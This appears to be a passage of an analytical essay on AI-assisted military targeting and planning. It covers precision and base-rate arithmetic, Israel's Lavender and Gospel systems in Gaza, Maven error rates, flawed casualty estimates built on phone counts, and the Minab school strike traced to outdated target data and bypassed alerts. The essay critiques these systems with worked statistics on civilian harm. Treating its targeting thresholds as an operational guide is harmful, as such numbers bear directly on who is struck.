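Someone has to supply V and C, and records of past decisions appear to offer a way to infer their ratio. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, a review of a book that Goldfarb co-wrote, describes turning a decision into a prediction by asking what a human would do. If commanders approved strikes at probabilities of 0.8 and above and refused the rest, the formula implies that C = 4V. Software could then apply that ratio to new targets.

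The records show what commanders did, not what they believed. If they privately took a stated 0.8 to mean 0.6, their real ratio of harm to gain was 1.5 to one. A refusal may reflect a shortage of bombs that week. Someone who passively approves everything down to a score of 0.3 will look like a person who thinks a wrong hit does less than half as much harm as a right one does good, even though they never weighed the two. Software trained on those approvals would adopt a threshold that came from inattention.

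Even a clean record of past decisions would reflect the values of particular officers, under the rules and government of the time. The people who live beside the depot had no say in those values. Averaging commanders' thresholds doesn't help much either, since a cautious commander's 0.95 and a bold one's 0.5 average to 0.725, which neither would defend.

Writing the numbers down still has some advantages. Officers who decide by feel also use an implied V and C, which may change with how tired they are, and lawyers and ministers can object to a ratio once it is stated. US forces already fix part of the judgment in advance by setting a level of expected civilian harm above which a strike needs higher approval. Goldfarb and Lindsay note that fixing judgment in advance concentrates decisions at the top, because one choice then covers many cases. Where cases differ too much for that, junior people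 on the spot make more of the decisions.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, doubt that rules can capture such judgment. They argue that a targeting system may correctly identify an enemy combatant but miss the reasons not to attack that person. George Orwell, who fought in Spain, gave a famous example that no sensible list of exceptions would have included: he didn't shoot at an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed along a trench, holding up his trousers.

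Wood and Rebera also say that if people could codify this capacity, they would probably have built it into the machines. This argument is weak, because machines learned to recognise faces from examples even though engineers never managed to write down rules for doing it. A language model might well flag the man with the trousers, but that doesn't mean an army should let the model decide how much he matters.

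### Software that writes the whole plan

Goldfarb and Lindsay had mostly classifiers and forecasts in mind, but staffs now ask language models for complete plans. Lindsay still counts this as prediction, and in a sense it is, because a plan can be a prediction of what a competent planner would write. But developers also train these models by rewarding answers that succeed or that human raters prefer, so the models are not purely imitating. If "prediction" is stretched to cover that too, almost any output qualifies, and a commander can no longer infer from "AI only predicts" what AI can't do.

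A plan also ranks targets, and the ranking depends on a value judgment. When a language model drafts the plan, that judgment comes from training texts, raters' preferences, the doctrine in the prompt, or a mixture that nobody can separate, and no one in the command has made it. So the useful part of Goldfarb and Lindsay's distinction concerns who has the authority to set the aims and who is accountable for them, regardless of what machines can produce.

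In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Christopher Denzel (2026), a US Marine Corps planner, describes using language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet inside Maven, at the headquarters of US Forces Japan. That headquarters handles military readiness, the alliance with Japan and diplomacy. The planners asked the models to define its role, and each answer was tidy and defensible but wrong in a different place, usually because it ranked one job below another. Since a new version took almost no effort to produce, the planners generated several and examined where each failed. They then advised the commander to accept three separate roles and stop looking for a single one.

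Denzel concludes that drafts that take little effort to produce are good for finding out where a commander has to choose, but also dangerous, because a plan that looks balanced and complete can hide the fact that nobody has chosen. Denzel has seen staffs treat a coherent recommendation as an acceptable substitute for a decision.

This is one planner's account, with no comparison group, and the models have improved since. Denzel's claim that better data or prompting can't fix the problem is only partly convincing. A model prompted to pick one main effort and sacrifice the rest will produce a lopsided plan, but that choice won't be the commander's. Denzel's better argument is that an authority asserts priority, so the data contain no fact about it for a model to find.

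### Guesses, explanations and feedback

In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) make the much stronger claim that command needs abductive logic while machine learning is inductive, and that no amount of data or computing power can turn induction into abduction. Induction generalises from cases. If most garages with heavy night deliveries turned out to be workshops, this one probably is too. Abduction looks for the best explanation of something odd. If the town's buses have begun to spend the night on the street, perhaps something else is occupying their bays.

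Denzel also argues that a campaign plan depends on a theory of why one action will lead to another, and that past patterns can't prove that theory for an enemy who adapts.

Hunter and Bowen are right that the bus example isn't a matter of counting earlier cases. But they infer what a machine can do from how it learned, and that inference has not held up. Language models often offer explanations for odd facts, and some are good. By late 2026 AI systems had proved major theorems, which takes more than repeating old patterns because someone or something has to find the idea that makes the proof work. An argument for keeping people in command shouldn't depend on machines being unable to reason.

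A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, so a system can make thousands of bad guesses, discard them and keep the good one. *LLMs for theory-building*, a newsletter essay, suggests that models can imitate abduction in roughly this way. Failed proofs waste only some electricity, but a military cannot use the same trial and error in war, bombing a thousand buildings to find out which theory about them was right.

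Some guesses in war can be checked before anyone acts. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), of the US Army War College, distinguishes these from plans and assessments of enemy intent. Operators can in principle verify that a vehicle is what the classifier called it, and retrain the model if it was wrong. But a plan's outcome may not show whether the plan was good, since a plan can fail despite being the best available or succeed by coincidence. Pfaff borrows terms from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, calling problems with a right answer puzzles and those without one mysteries.

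Expert opinion is a poor substitute for an objective check of a plan's quality. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes a test of CADET, an experimental planning aid, in which judges graded plans without being told to expect computer-made ones. CADET worked almost a hundred times faster than a human staff with no loss of quality. But average grades for the sets of plans ranged from 3.9 to 5.0 out of ten, with standard deviations of 1.6 to 2.4, and judges differed sharply over the same plan. If experts can't agree on which plan is good, a model trained on their grades will learn little beyond how to produce an average plan.

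Feedback on targets is also lopsided. A force may learn that it hit the wrong building if someone investigates the rubble, but it will seldom learn that a building it declined to strike was a valid target. Software trained only on strikes therefore lacks evidence about the buildings the force left alone, and its evidence about the strikes depends on how thoroughly someone investigated them.

In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's planned missile shield. As Lindsay recounts, Parnas objected that the software would have to work the first time, against decoys with unknown characteristics, in a war of 30 to 90 minutes. Programmers had fixed earlier military software in the field, even flying out to ships by helicopter, but this war would leave no time for that. Targeting aids in a campaign of several months face a less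 extreme version of this problem, because their users can find and correct errors, provided someone collects the results.

All of this shows that nobody can measure well how good a machine's war plans are, not that the plans are bad. Skill that a model gains from code and mathematics may carry over to war. Generals' plans are also hard to assess, because generals fight few wars. An article in War on the Rocks argues that advanced AI should still shape command decisions, including with strategies that may be brilliant but incomprehensible. That would be fine in a board game, where the result shows whether an incomprehensible strategy was also brilliant. But a commander has to decide before there is any result, and without reasons that people can examine, the commander can rely only on the machine's reputation in other fields.

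### The case for wider use in planning

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's case for AI mostly avoids this difficulty because the tasks they pick largely have answers that a computer can check. One is keeping artillery supplied with ammunition. The other is planning air strikes, which in the US system takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the first mission. Planners have to match targets to weapons, aircraft, crews, escorts and refuelling tankers, and they do much of this work in spreadsheets and slides that different headquarters struggle to keep consistent.

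One proposal is to automate scheduling first. Algorithms like those parcel companies use to assign vehicles to deliveries could draw up the air plan in minutes, cutting a step of 12 to 18 hours to a few hours including review. Software can also catch clear errors before take-off, such as one tanker being sent to two places at once. Late changes, which now force planners to rework everything that depends on them, would become manageable. With shared data, people would also be less likely to work from an old target list after a building has moved to the no-strike list.

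They leave weaponeering and detailed mission planning to experienced people and give language models a narrow role, such as preparing versions of orders for allies. That is prudent, because language models proved unreliable at calculation and at reasoning about geography in experiments at the US Army War College, reported in Military Strategy Magazine. Newer models, or models that use other software for arithmetic, may well do better.

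Goldfarb and Lindsay would mostly agree with this, since scheduling is in or close to the category of tasks where they expect automation to work. However, the benefits are only projections, because the proposed systems don't exist yet. The data are also worse than the comparison with parcels implies. Army units' supply reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco regard access to data as a bigger obstacle than writing the software.

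The parcel comparison also leaves out the need to judge how important each mission is. A delivery company doesn't have to decide whose parcel matters more, because customers pay for express delivery. When an air staff adds an urgent target, another mission loses its tanker, and that mission may be protecting troops on the ground. The scheduling software can list the missions that could lose a tanker and work out the consequences of each choice, but a person has to set the priorities.

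## Error rates when real targets are rare, hidden or changing

An officer who strikes only at a probability of 90 per cent or more needs to know what share of the cases that the software marks as targets really are targets. Instead, developers often quote the share of all cases that the software classifies correctly. When the base rate (the proportion of real targets among everything the system examines) is low, this figure can be high even if most of the marked cases are not targets.

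### How an accurate system produces a wrong list

Suppose 2,000 fighters live among 100,000 people, a base rate of 2 per cent. A system marks 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly marks 5 per cent of everyone else. It finds 1,800 fighters and misses 200. But it also marks 4,900 of the other 98,000 people, so only 27 per cent of the 6,700 people it marks are fighters.

The system classifies 94,900 of the 100,000 people correctly, so its vendor could truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy, even though a program that marked nobody as a target would be 98 per cent accurate.

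Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of real targets that the system marks, and *f* for the share of everyone else that it marks, which statisticians call the false positive rate. Then:

precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The same calculation can be done in odds. Before the software runs, the odds that a given person is a fighter are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A mark multiplies those odds by *s*/*f*, which is 18 here, so the odds become 18 to 49, or a probability of 27 per cent. If better software cuts the share of non-fighters wrongly marked from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, a mark multiplies the odds by 90, and precision rises to 65 per cent. Finding every fighter while still wrongly marking 5 per cent of non-fighters would raise precision only to 29 per cent. To reach the officer's 90 per cent, the system could wrongly mark no more than about 200 of the 98,000 non-fighters, or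 one in 490.

The next table keeps the software the same and changes only the number of fighters.

| Fighters among 100,000 people | People marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 95 per cent |
| 20,000 | 22,000 | 82 per cent |
| 10,000 | 13,500 | 67 per cent |
| 2,000 | 6,700 | 27 per cent |
| 500 | 5,425 | 8 per cent |

The top row resembles a laboratory test with equal numbers of targets and non-targets, which is convenient but gives a misleading estimate of a classifier's precision in a town. The table also shows how the same software can become less precise during a campaign, as fighters die or leave and civilians stay.

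A staff can raise the base rate by searching a narrower group. Men whom a drone has filmed leaving a launch site at night are a much better group to search than a whole city, although the search will then miss fighters elsewhere.

### What moving the threshold does

Without better software, a staff can still cut the share of non-fighters wrongly marked from 5 to 1 per cent by raising the threshold, the score a person needs to go on the list. It will also miss more fighters, because some have middling scores. How many more depends on how much the two groups' scores overlap. The figures below assume that the scores of fighters and non-fighters follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold marks 90 per cent of fighters and 5 per cent of non-fighters, as above.

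| Threshold | Others wrongly marked | Fighters found | Fighters missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 98 | 870 | 1,130 | 90 per cent |
| Strict | 980 | 1,450 | 550 | 60 per cent |
| As in the example | 4,900 | 1,800 | 200 | 27 per cent |
| Loose | 9,800 | 1,900 | 100 | 16 per cent |

Going from the example's threshold to the loose one adds 5,000 names, of which 100 belong to fighters. That is 2 per cent, the same as in the whole population, so choosing the extra names at random would have found as many fighters on average.

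Precision is also an average over the list, and people near the threshold are less likely than average to be fighters. On the very strict list, 90 per cent are fighters, but someone who barely made the list has about a 70 per cent chance of being one. An officer who requires a 90 per cent chance for each strike would have to set the threshold even higher, and would miss well over half of the fighters.

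### Lavender's 37,000 names

Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people, is the best-documented case of such a list. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets in the Gaza war. They said Lavender rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. They said that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants.

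The officers said that about two weeks into the war, which began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. The staff judged that Lavender was right about the person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

Because the sample consisted of people already marked, the 90 per cent is an estimate of precision. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were false positives. Responsible Statecraft, an American online magazine, called the other 10 per cent a "false positive rate". In statistics, that would mean Lavender marked a tenth of all the people who weren't militants, or over 220,000 people, six times as many as were on the list. The false positive rate implied by these figures is about 0.16 per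 cent, or one non-militant in roughly 600. The reported precision, if correct, would be an impressive result for a search of a whole population, but it doesn't measure how many militants the system missed.

The precision estimate depends far more on what the checkers counted as correct than on sampling error, which is about three and a half percentage points either way for a sample of 300. Hamas also governed Gaza, so "affiliated with Hamas" can describe a policeman or a clerk as well as a member of a rocket crew. If a quarter of the people the checkers accepted had no part in the military wing, precision for fighters would be 67.5 per cent, and about 12,000 of the 37,000 people listed would not be fighters.

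The 90 per cent figure also applies only to one threshold at one time. B., a senior officer among Abraham's sources, said they attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets. B. also said the machine started to bring up civil defence workers and police officers when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly. If the sample came from a stricter list, the figure does not apply to the names that a looser setting added, which are the most likely to be wrong.

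Another source defended the practice by saying that even without certainty about a given name, "you know that statistically it's fine". But an average can hide a group with a much higher error rate. A list that is 90 per cent accurate overall could consist of 33,000 names at 97 per cent and 4,000 at 32 per cent, and if most of those 4,000 were policemen and rescue workers, an analyst could have picked them out. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify each person they target, so a good average for the list doesn't satisfy it.

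A correct strike also requires more than being right about membership. Other software linked each person to a phone and a family home and alerted officers when the phone's user seemed to be there. If the judgements about membership, the phone's owner and the person's presence were each right nine times in ten, and the errors were independent, all three would be right in 73 per cent of strikes. The real rates are unknown, but B. told Abraham that a common error was to bomb a son, a brother or a stranger to whom the target had given his phone. *'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), a companion article to their documentary film based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, reports that in many cases the target was not in the house.

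### Why a test result may not hold in war

A sample like Lavender's reflects the conditions in which the army took it. War causes a lot of distribution shift, in which the cases a system is used on come to differ from those it was built or tested on. Human Rights Watch (2024) points out that Israel's digital tools relied partly on data collected before the war. On 13 October 2023 the Israeli military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. Frequent changes of address reportedly raised a person's Lavender score. In peacetime they might suggest that someone was hiding, but after the evacuation order they suggested that the person had been displaced from Gaza City.

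In the example with 2,000 fighters, if an evacuation doubles the share of non-fighters whom the system wrongly marks from 5 to 10 per cent, precision falls from 27 to 16 per cent even with the same software. Analysts can retrain the system or raise the threshold, but they must first notice the change, and retraining requires reliable wartime examples. Abraham's sources said that the displacement of almost the whole population eventually made it harder for the army to rely on its databases and its programs for locating people at home.

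Image recognition has the same weakness, and the best-known figures are for Maven, the American targeting aid. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven correctly identified objects such as tanks about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its rate fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions such as snow. These figures are out of date, because image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but the size of the drop still matters. A buyer who knew only the 60 per cent figure would have expected twice as many correct identifications in snow as the system delivered.

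On the 2024 figures, Maven could still have helped the analysts. If its misses had been independent of theirs, the two together would have found about 94 per cent of the tanks, more than the analysts alone. But that assumption fails in snow, which hides tanks from both.

An enemy can also deliberately change the data. If fighters learn that phone records give them away and leave their phones at home, the system in the example might find 45 per cent of them instead of 90. It would still wrongly mark 4,900 other people, who have no reason to hide, so precision would again fall to 16 per cent.

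Targets sometimes conceal their meaning with code words. A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, reprinted by the NZ Herald, reported that Hamas members often used *batikh*, the Arabic for watermelon, to mean a bomb. Israel's software couldn't distinguish these conversations from ones about fruit. Flagging every mention would have overwhelmed analysts with false positives, but ignoring the word would have missed references to bombs. An internal audit also found that some of the Arabic-language tools failed to interpret important slang.

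Camouflage can help an enemy find what it is meant to hide. The Post reported that Israel trained an image-recognition model to search thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to conceal the digging for buried rockets, which reduced a week of work to 30 minutes. The model would miss sites if Hamas switched to a different fabric, and it would produce false alarms if farmers used the same one.

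The war in Ukraine has produced many shapes that no peacetime image collection would contain. From 2024 Russian crews welded large sheet-metal sheds over some of their tanks to protect them from drones, and a classifier trained on bare tanks may fail to recognise the covered tanks. Decoys cause the opposite error, in which a fake is mistaken for a real target. In 2022 The Washington Post reported that wooden Ukrainian replicas of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. More training images of real launchers wouldn't have helped much, because the replicas were built to look like them. A sensor that measured heat or metal might have helped, although the Ukrainians could have fooled a heat sensor by adding a heater.

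### Uncertain labels and missing answers

Software that learns from examples needs somebody to label them, and labelling someone a member of an armed group is an intelligence judgement. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. The system then treated a rescue worker's pattern of calls as a sign of militancy, which made it more likely to mark other civilians with similar patterns.

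Testing can miss errors of this kind. If the checkers use the same loose definition as the trainers, they will record a success when the system marks a rescue worker as a target, and the measured error rate will stay low.

The Lieber Institute at West Point, which studies the law of war, describes Lavender as supervised learning, meaning that it trained on labelled examples. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) more specifically call the method positive-unlabelled learning. The software receives data on a small number of confirmed militants and a large number of people nobody has classified, and it scores everyone by their statistical similarity to the confirmed militants.

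Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed in 2008 that software trained to tell confirmed cases from unlabelled ones can recover the real probabilities if the confirmed cases are a random sample of all the real ones. Suppose analysts have confirmed a random fifth of all fighters, and 100 people share a certain profile, ten of them confirmed fighters. Dividing ten by a fifth gives an estimate of 50 fighters in the group, or a 50 per cent probability that any one of the 100 is a fighter.

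Suppose the profile is typical of commanders, whom analysts have watched for years, and analysts have confirmed four in five of the fighters who fit it. The ten confirmed cases then imply only 12 or 13 fighters, so the estimate of 50 is four times too high. If the profile were instead typical of junior fighters, whom nobody watched, the estimate would be too low.

This condition probably didn't hold in Gaza. B. said that the army "didn't know who the junior operatives were", because Israel hadn't routinely tracked them before the war, and that it used Lavender mainly to find them. The developers may have corrected for this in ways that nobody has made public. If they didn't, a score of 80 measures how closely a person resembles the militants Israel already knew about, and the probability that the person is a militant may be much higher or lower than 80 per cent.

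A strike often destroys the evidence that would show whether the target was a militant. Investigators cannot question the dead man, and his phone and papers may be buried in the rubble. If the force records every man it kills as a militant, its measured error rate drops to zero, however often the software misidentified people.

Investigators also need to know which strikes involved the software. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the US military said it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. Without a record of that use, even careful investigators who established who died could not determine whether a targeting aid had contributed to the mistake, and its developers could not learn from it. Keeping the record would take little extra work, since the software already has to store the target's file.

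### Errors that every output shares

When a hundred analysts make independent mistakes, they overestimate some things and underestimate others, so part of the error cancels out when their results are added up. The errors don't cancel when one program makes the same mistake a hundred times.

Suppose a staff estimates how many people are in each of 50 buildings, and each estimate is typically off by four. If the errors are independent, the total is typically off by about 28, because its error grows only with the square root of the number of buildings. If every estimate is four too low for the same reason, the total is 200 too low.

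Partly shared errors are nearly as stubborn. If *n* estimates each have an error variance of σ² and any two of them have a correlation of *r*, the variance of their average is:

σ²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Only the second term shrinks as estimates accumulate. Even with a correlation of 0.25, a hundred estimates contain less information than four independent ones.

A soldier told the Post that the army had ordered the soldier's unit to estimate civilian casualties for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The analysts used the number of mobile phones connecting to a nearby tower as the number of people in the district, then divided it by the number thought to live there. If occupancy was 25 per cent or less, a traffic-light display turned green, which was enough to pass the building to a commander for a decision. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose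 phone was off or out of power.

In a district where 10,000 people normally live, 5,000 might remain, only 2,400 of them with a working phone. The display would show 24 per cent and every building would turn green, although half the residents were still there. An analyst who checked the result against the other 49 buildings would be wrongly reassured, because all of them share the fault. The soldier thought phoning residents to ask whether they were home would have been more accurate, though much slower.

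Errors can also spread from one program to another. The Post described Gospel, Israel's system for finding buildings, as made up of hundreds of predictive algorithms, with Lavender's estimates among its inputs. Analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. One former senior official doubted that even the people preparing the reports always knew. A commander who saw two findings agree therefore couldn't tell whether both relied on the same wrong phone number.

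Uniform errors can be easier to correct. When somebody finds the fault in a program, one correction fixes every later output, while nobody can change the habits of a hundred tired officers overnight. B. defended the software by saying that after the October attack he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. That is a real consideration, and people often compare targeting aids with a calm, careful analyst who was not actually available. However, the software still uses the definitions, data and threshold that people gave it in the weeks after the attack.

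### How closely people checked the names

Human review could have removed many of these errors, but accounts of it conflict. B. told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only whether the person was male, often by listening to a voice, because the armed groups' military wings have no women. If half of the 3,700 presumed false positives had been women, this check would have removed 1,850 names and left the 1,850 men. If Lavender had marked mostly men, the check would have removed far fewer names.

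The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described what the newspaper called a system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful, and commanders had to assess the expected civilian harm from each strike.

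Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with what an Israeli officer had said in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. The officer, who headed the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that finds dangerous people by their likeness to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set the threshold, though people made the final decisions. The rest of the IDF's statement describes what its rules required, which does not establish that units under pressure followed them.

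The Post's investigation found more variation than either side describes. Analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender. Before the war, the army required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but it reduced this to one at the start of the war. In some cases, poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any confirmation, and one source said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male.

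In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how military cadets use algorithmic advice, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) conclude that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. The Post reporting they cite only partly supports them. It shows that reviews lasting seconds were not the general practice, but it also confirms that some strikes went ahead with almost no review. RUSI, a British defence think tank, cautions in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the systems.

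Kahn and colleagues' claims about the confidence levels are better supported, and Abraham's sources agree with them more than the footnote suggests. People decided who counted as an operative, lowered the threshold when targets ran short, and dropped the demand for a second source. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, also stresses that loosely set search parameters lengthen the list of targets.

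The reported figures of 37,000 names, 3,700 of them wrong, can illustrate the large effect of dropping human sources. Suppose a human source confirms nine in ten real militants and wrongly confirms one in twenty people who are not militants, independently of Lavender and of any other source.

| Confirmation required | Real militants left on the list | Wrong people left on the list |
|---|---|---|
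| Two human sources | 26,973 | 9 |
| One human source | 29,970 | 185 |
| None | 33,300 | 3,700 |

Real informants would do worse than this, because they share rumours with each other and with the people whose calls the software analyses. It may also have been impossible to find two sources for each of tens of thousands of people. One intelligence officer defended the shortcuts to Abraham by saying that checking was worth an officer's time for a senior commander but not for a junior militant.

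The formula for when a strike's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm requires stronger evidence for less valuable targets. Suppose it requires a probability of 90 per cent that a target is a senior commander. If killing a junior militant is worth a tenth as much and a wrong hit is just as bad, the requirement rises to about 99 per cent. According to the sources, the army instead required the least evidence for the targets it had least to gain from striking. Under the formula, a shortage of time to check junior targets is a reason to strike fewer of them.

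## Out-of-date data: the strike on the school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school occupied a building that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and US targeting data still listed it as part of the base. The entry was probably correct when someone made it, and the error could occur without anyone misreading a phone record or a blurred photograph.

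### From naval building to school

Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the building and the rest of the base. The New York Times (2026) found in satellite images that the nearby watchtowers had disappeared, three public entrances had opened, a sports field had appeared on the asphalt, and the walls had turned blue and pink. According to Iranian press accounts collected by Airwars (2026), which documents civilian deaths in war, boys had classes on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though many reports describe a girls' school.

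The change was easy to discover. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, notes that the school had been online for years and that open mapping data showed the conversion. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti's article for the news site Semafor, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

In 2019 at least one American analyst also noticed that the site seemed to have turned from a naval facility into a school, but recorded this in a digital tool with no link to the official database from which the military develops targets. The news agency Bloomberg revealed this on 27 June 2026, and both Зеркало.az's *Bloomberg* (2026) and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarise its findings. People reviewed the site several more times in later years without correcting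 the database.

The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees both, had long paid more attention to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles than to Iran's navy, so an old entry for a small naval site was likely to go uncorrected.

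The Decoder also reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence had stood for at least three years and an analyst could already see signs of a school. The imagery's age therefore explains less of the error than it seems to. Someone could have found the change by comparing the picture with an earlier one, or by asking why a naval building had a painted play area.

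### How the building passed the checks

The school building was on a US target list, as The Washington Post (2026) reported in March. Former officers told Albergotti that the United States compiles such lists over decades. Central Command, the headquarters running the war, maintains the list for Iran, and military lawyers review it. In a letter, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) calls these "lists of verified targets". If anyone verified the school building as a target, they apparently relied on information that was years old.

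The DIA's data still coded the school as a military target when the agency passed them to Central Command. Officers there were responsible for checking the data, which they used to produce coordinates. Intelligence officers should update old DIA data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but they sometimes skip this step in the first days of a war.

According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers also look over each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can request a computer-vision check that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. In March it was unclear whether anyone had requested one for Minab. The order of these steps seems backwards, because the tool that is best at finding changes runs only after a person notices one, and a reviewer who has only the old file has little reason to suspect a change.

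Vetting, the optional check by intelligence agencies, has a similar weakness. US doctrine calls for it when a target may have a civilian use, but staff can't see that possibility in an entry that describes a naval building. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. It remains unclear whether Central Command requested vetting.

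Just Security argues that lawyers would not have caught the error either, because they would have relied on the same DIA classification. The estimate of civilian harm would also have been wrong, since planners who expected an unoccupied military building would have forecast few civilian deaths. All these checks relied on the same wrong entry, so passing several was hardly stronger evidence that the target was military than passing one.

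On 7 July CNN cited three sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly displayed alerts that the intelligence was years old and, in a phrase quoted by Common Dreams, "needed to be re-vetted". Two of them said that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", to have targets ready for the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), a source also said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site but that the findings never reached the database.

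The alerts described in these accounts concerned the age of the intelligence, not whether the building was a school. Intelligence on many of the Iranian targets was reportedly more than a decade old, so an age warning may have appeared beside much of the target list, and people learn to ignore warnings they see that often.

That helps explain the commanders' decision but does little to defend it. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), 25 senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Because the target was a fixed building, checking it again before the war began need not have delayed the strike.

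### The strike and the counts of the dead

The school was already closing because the war had started. Many parents said they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the strike. A teacher who survived put the first impact at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. Others described a longer gap, during which the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents before the second missile hit that room. Airwars counts at least two missiles, and Just Security counts three.

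The time between the first and second impacts matters for judging who could have prevented some of the deaths. If it was less than a minute, nobody could realistically have examined the first impact and called off the second missile. A gap of many minutes would raise the question of whether anyone examined the first impact.

Reports of the death toll also differ. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, NPR, 2026) gives an early figure. In July, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) cited Iranian state media for the toll.

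| Who gave the count | Date in 2026 | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, quoted by The New York Times | 11 March | At least 175, most of them children |
| Bowman and colleagues | 11 March | At least 165 civilians |
| Prosecutor of Minab County | 9 April | 156, including 120 pupils |
| Iranian state media, quoted by Cohen | July | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Airwars | 8 October | At least 157, including 123 children |

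The prosecutor's count consists of 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. It replaced an earlier official total of 168 dead. The later figure of 168 children therefore looks like the old total, mistaken for the number of children. Airwars has the best-supported count, 157 dead, because its researchers identified each of them by name. The senators' letter still gave at least 175 deaths in July, three months after the prosecutor's revision.

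### Changing explanations

By 11 March, a preliminary US inquiry had found American forces responsible and traced the strike to outdated data. President Trump had blamed Iran four days earlier, but investigators believe a Tomahawk missile hit the school, and Iran has none. Officials told The New York Times that they had examined whether AI models or other software were at fault, but thought new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected ordinary human error. On 18 March, Albergotti's sources agreed, blaming the people who analyse images and maintain the lists.

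A similar failure occurred in 1999, long before Maven. The CIA, working from old maps, wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting air strike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were spread too thin. The Belgrade strike shows that such failures can happen without AI, but it doesn't rule out a role for AI at Minab.

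Bloomberg's June report emphasized the missed note and the unconnected systems, while CNN's July report emphasized the ignored alerts. They place the blame on different people. If the unconnected databases were the only failure, the commanders would have acted on the best record they had, and most of the fault would lie with whoever left the databases unconnected for years. If the commanders also dismissed warnings, they knew the record was weak. Both reports can be true, because the note was about the building's use and the alerts were about the entry's age.

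Just Security considered a war-crimes prosecution unlikely, because nobody in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. Negligence can be enough for dereliction of duty, an offence under US military law. An ignored alert about old data fits dereliction much better than a war crime, because someone can know that an entry is old without knowing that there are children inside the building.

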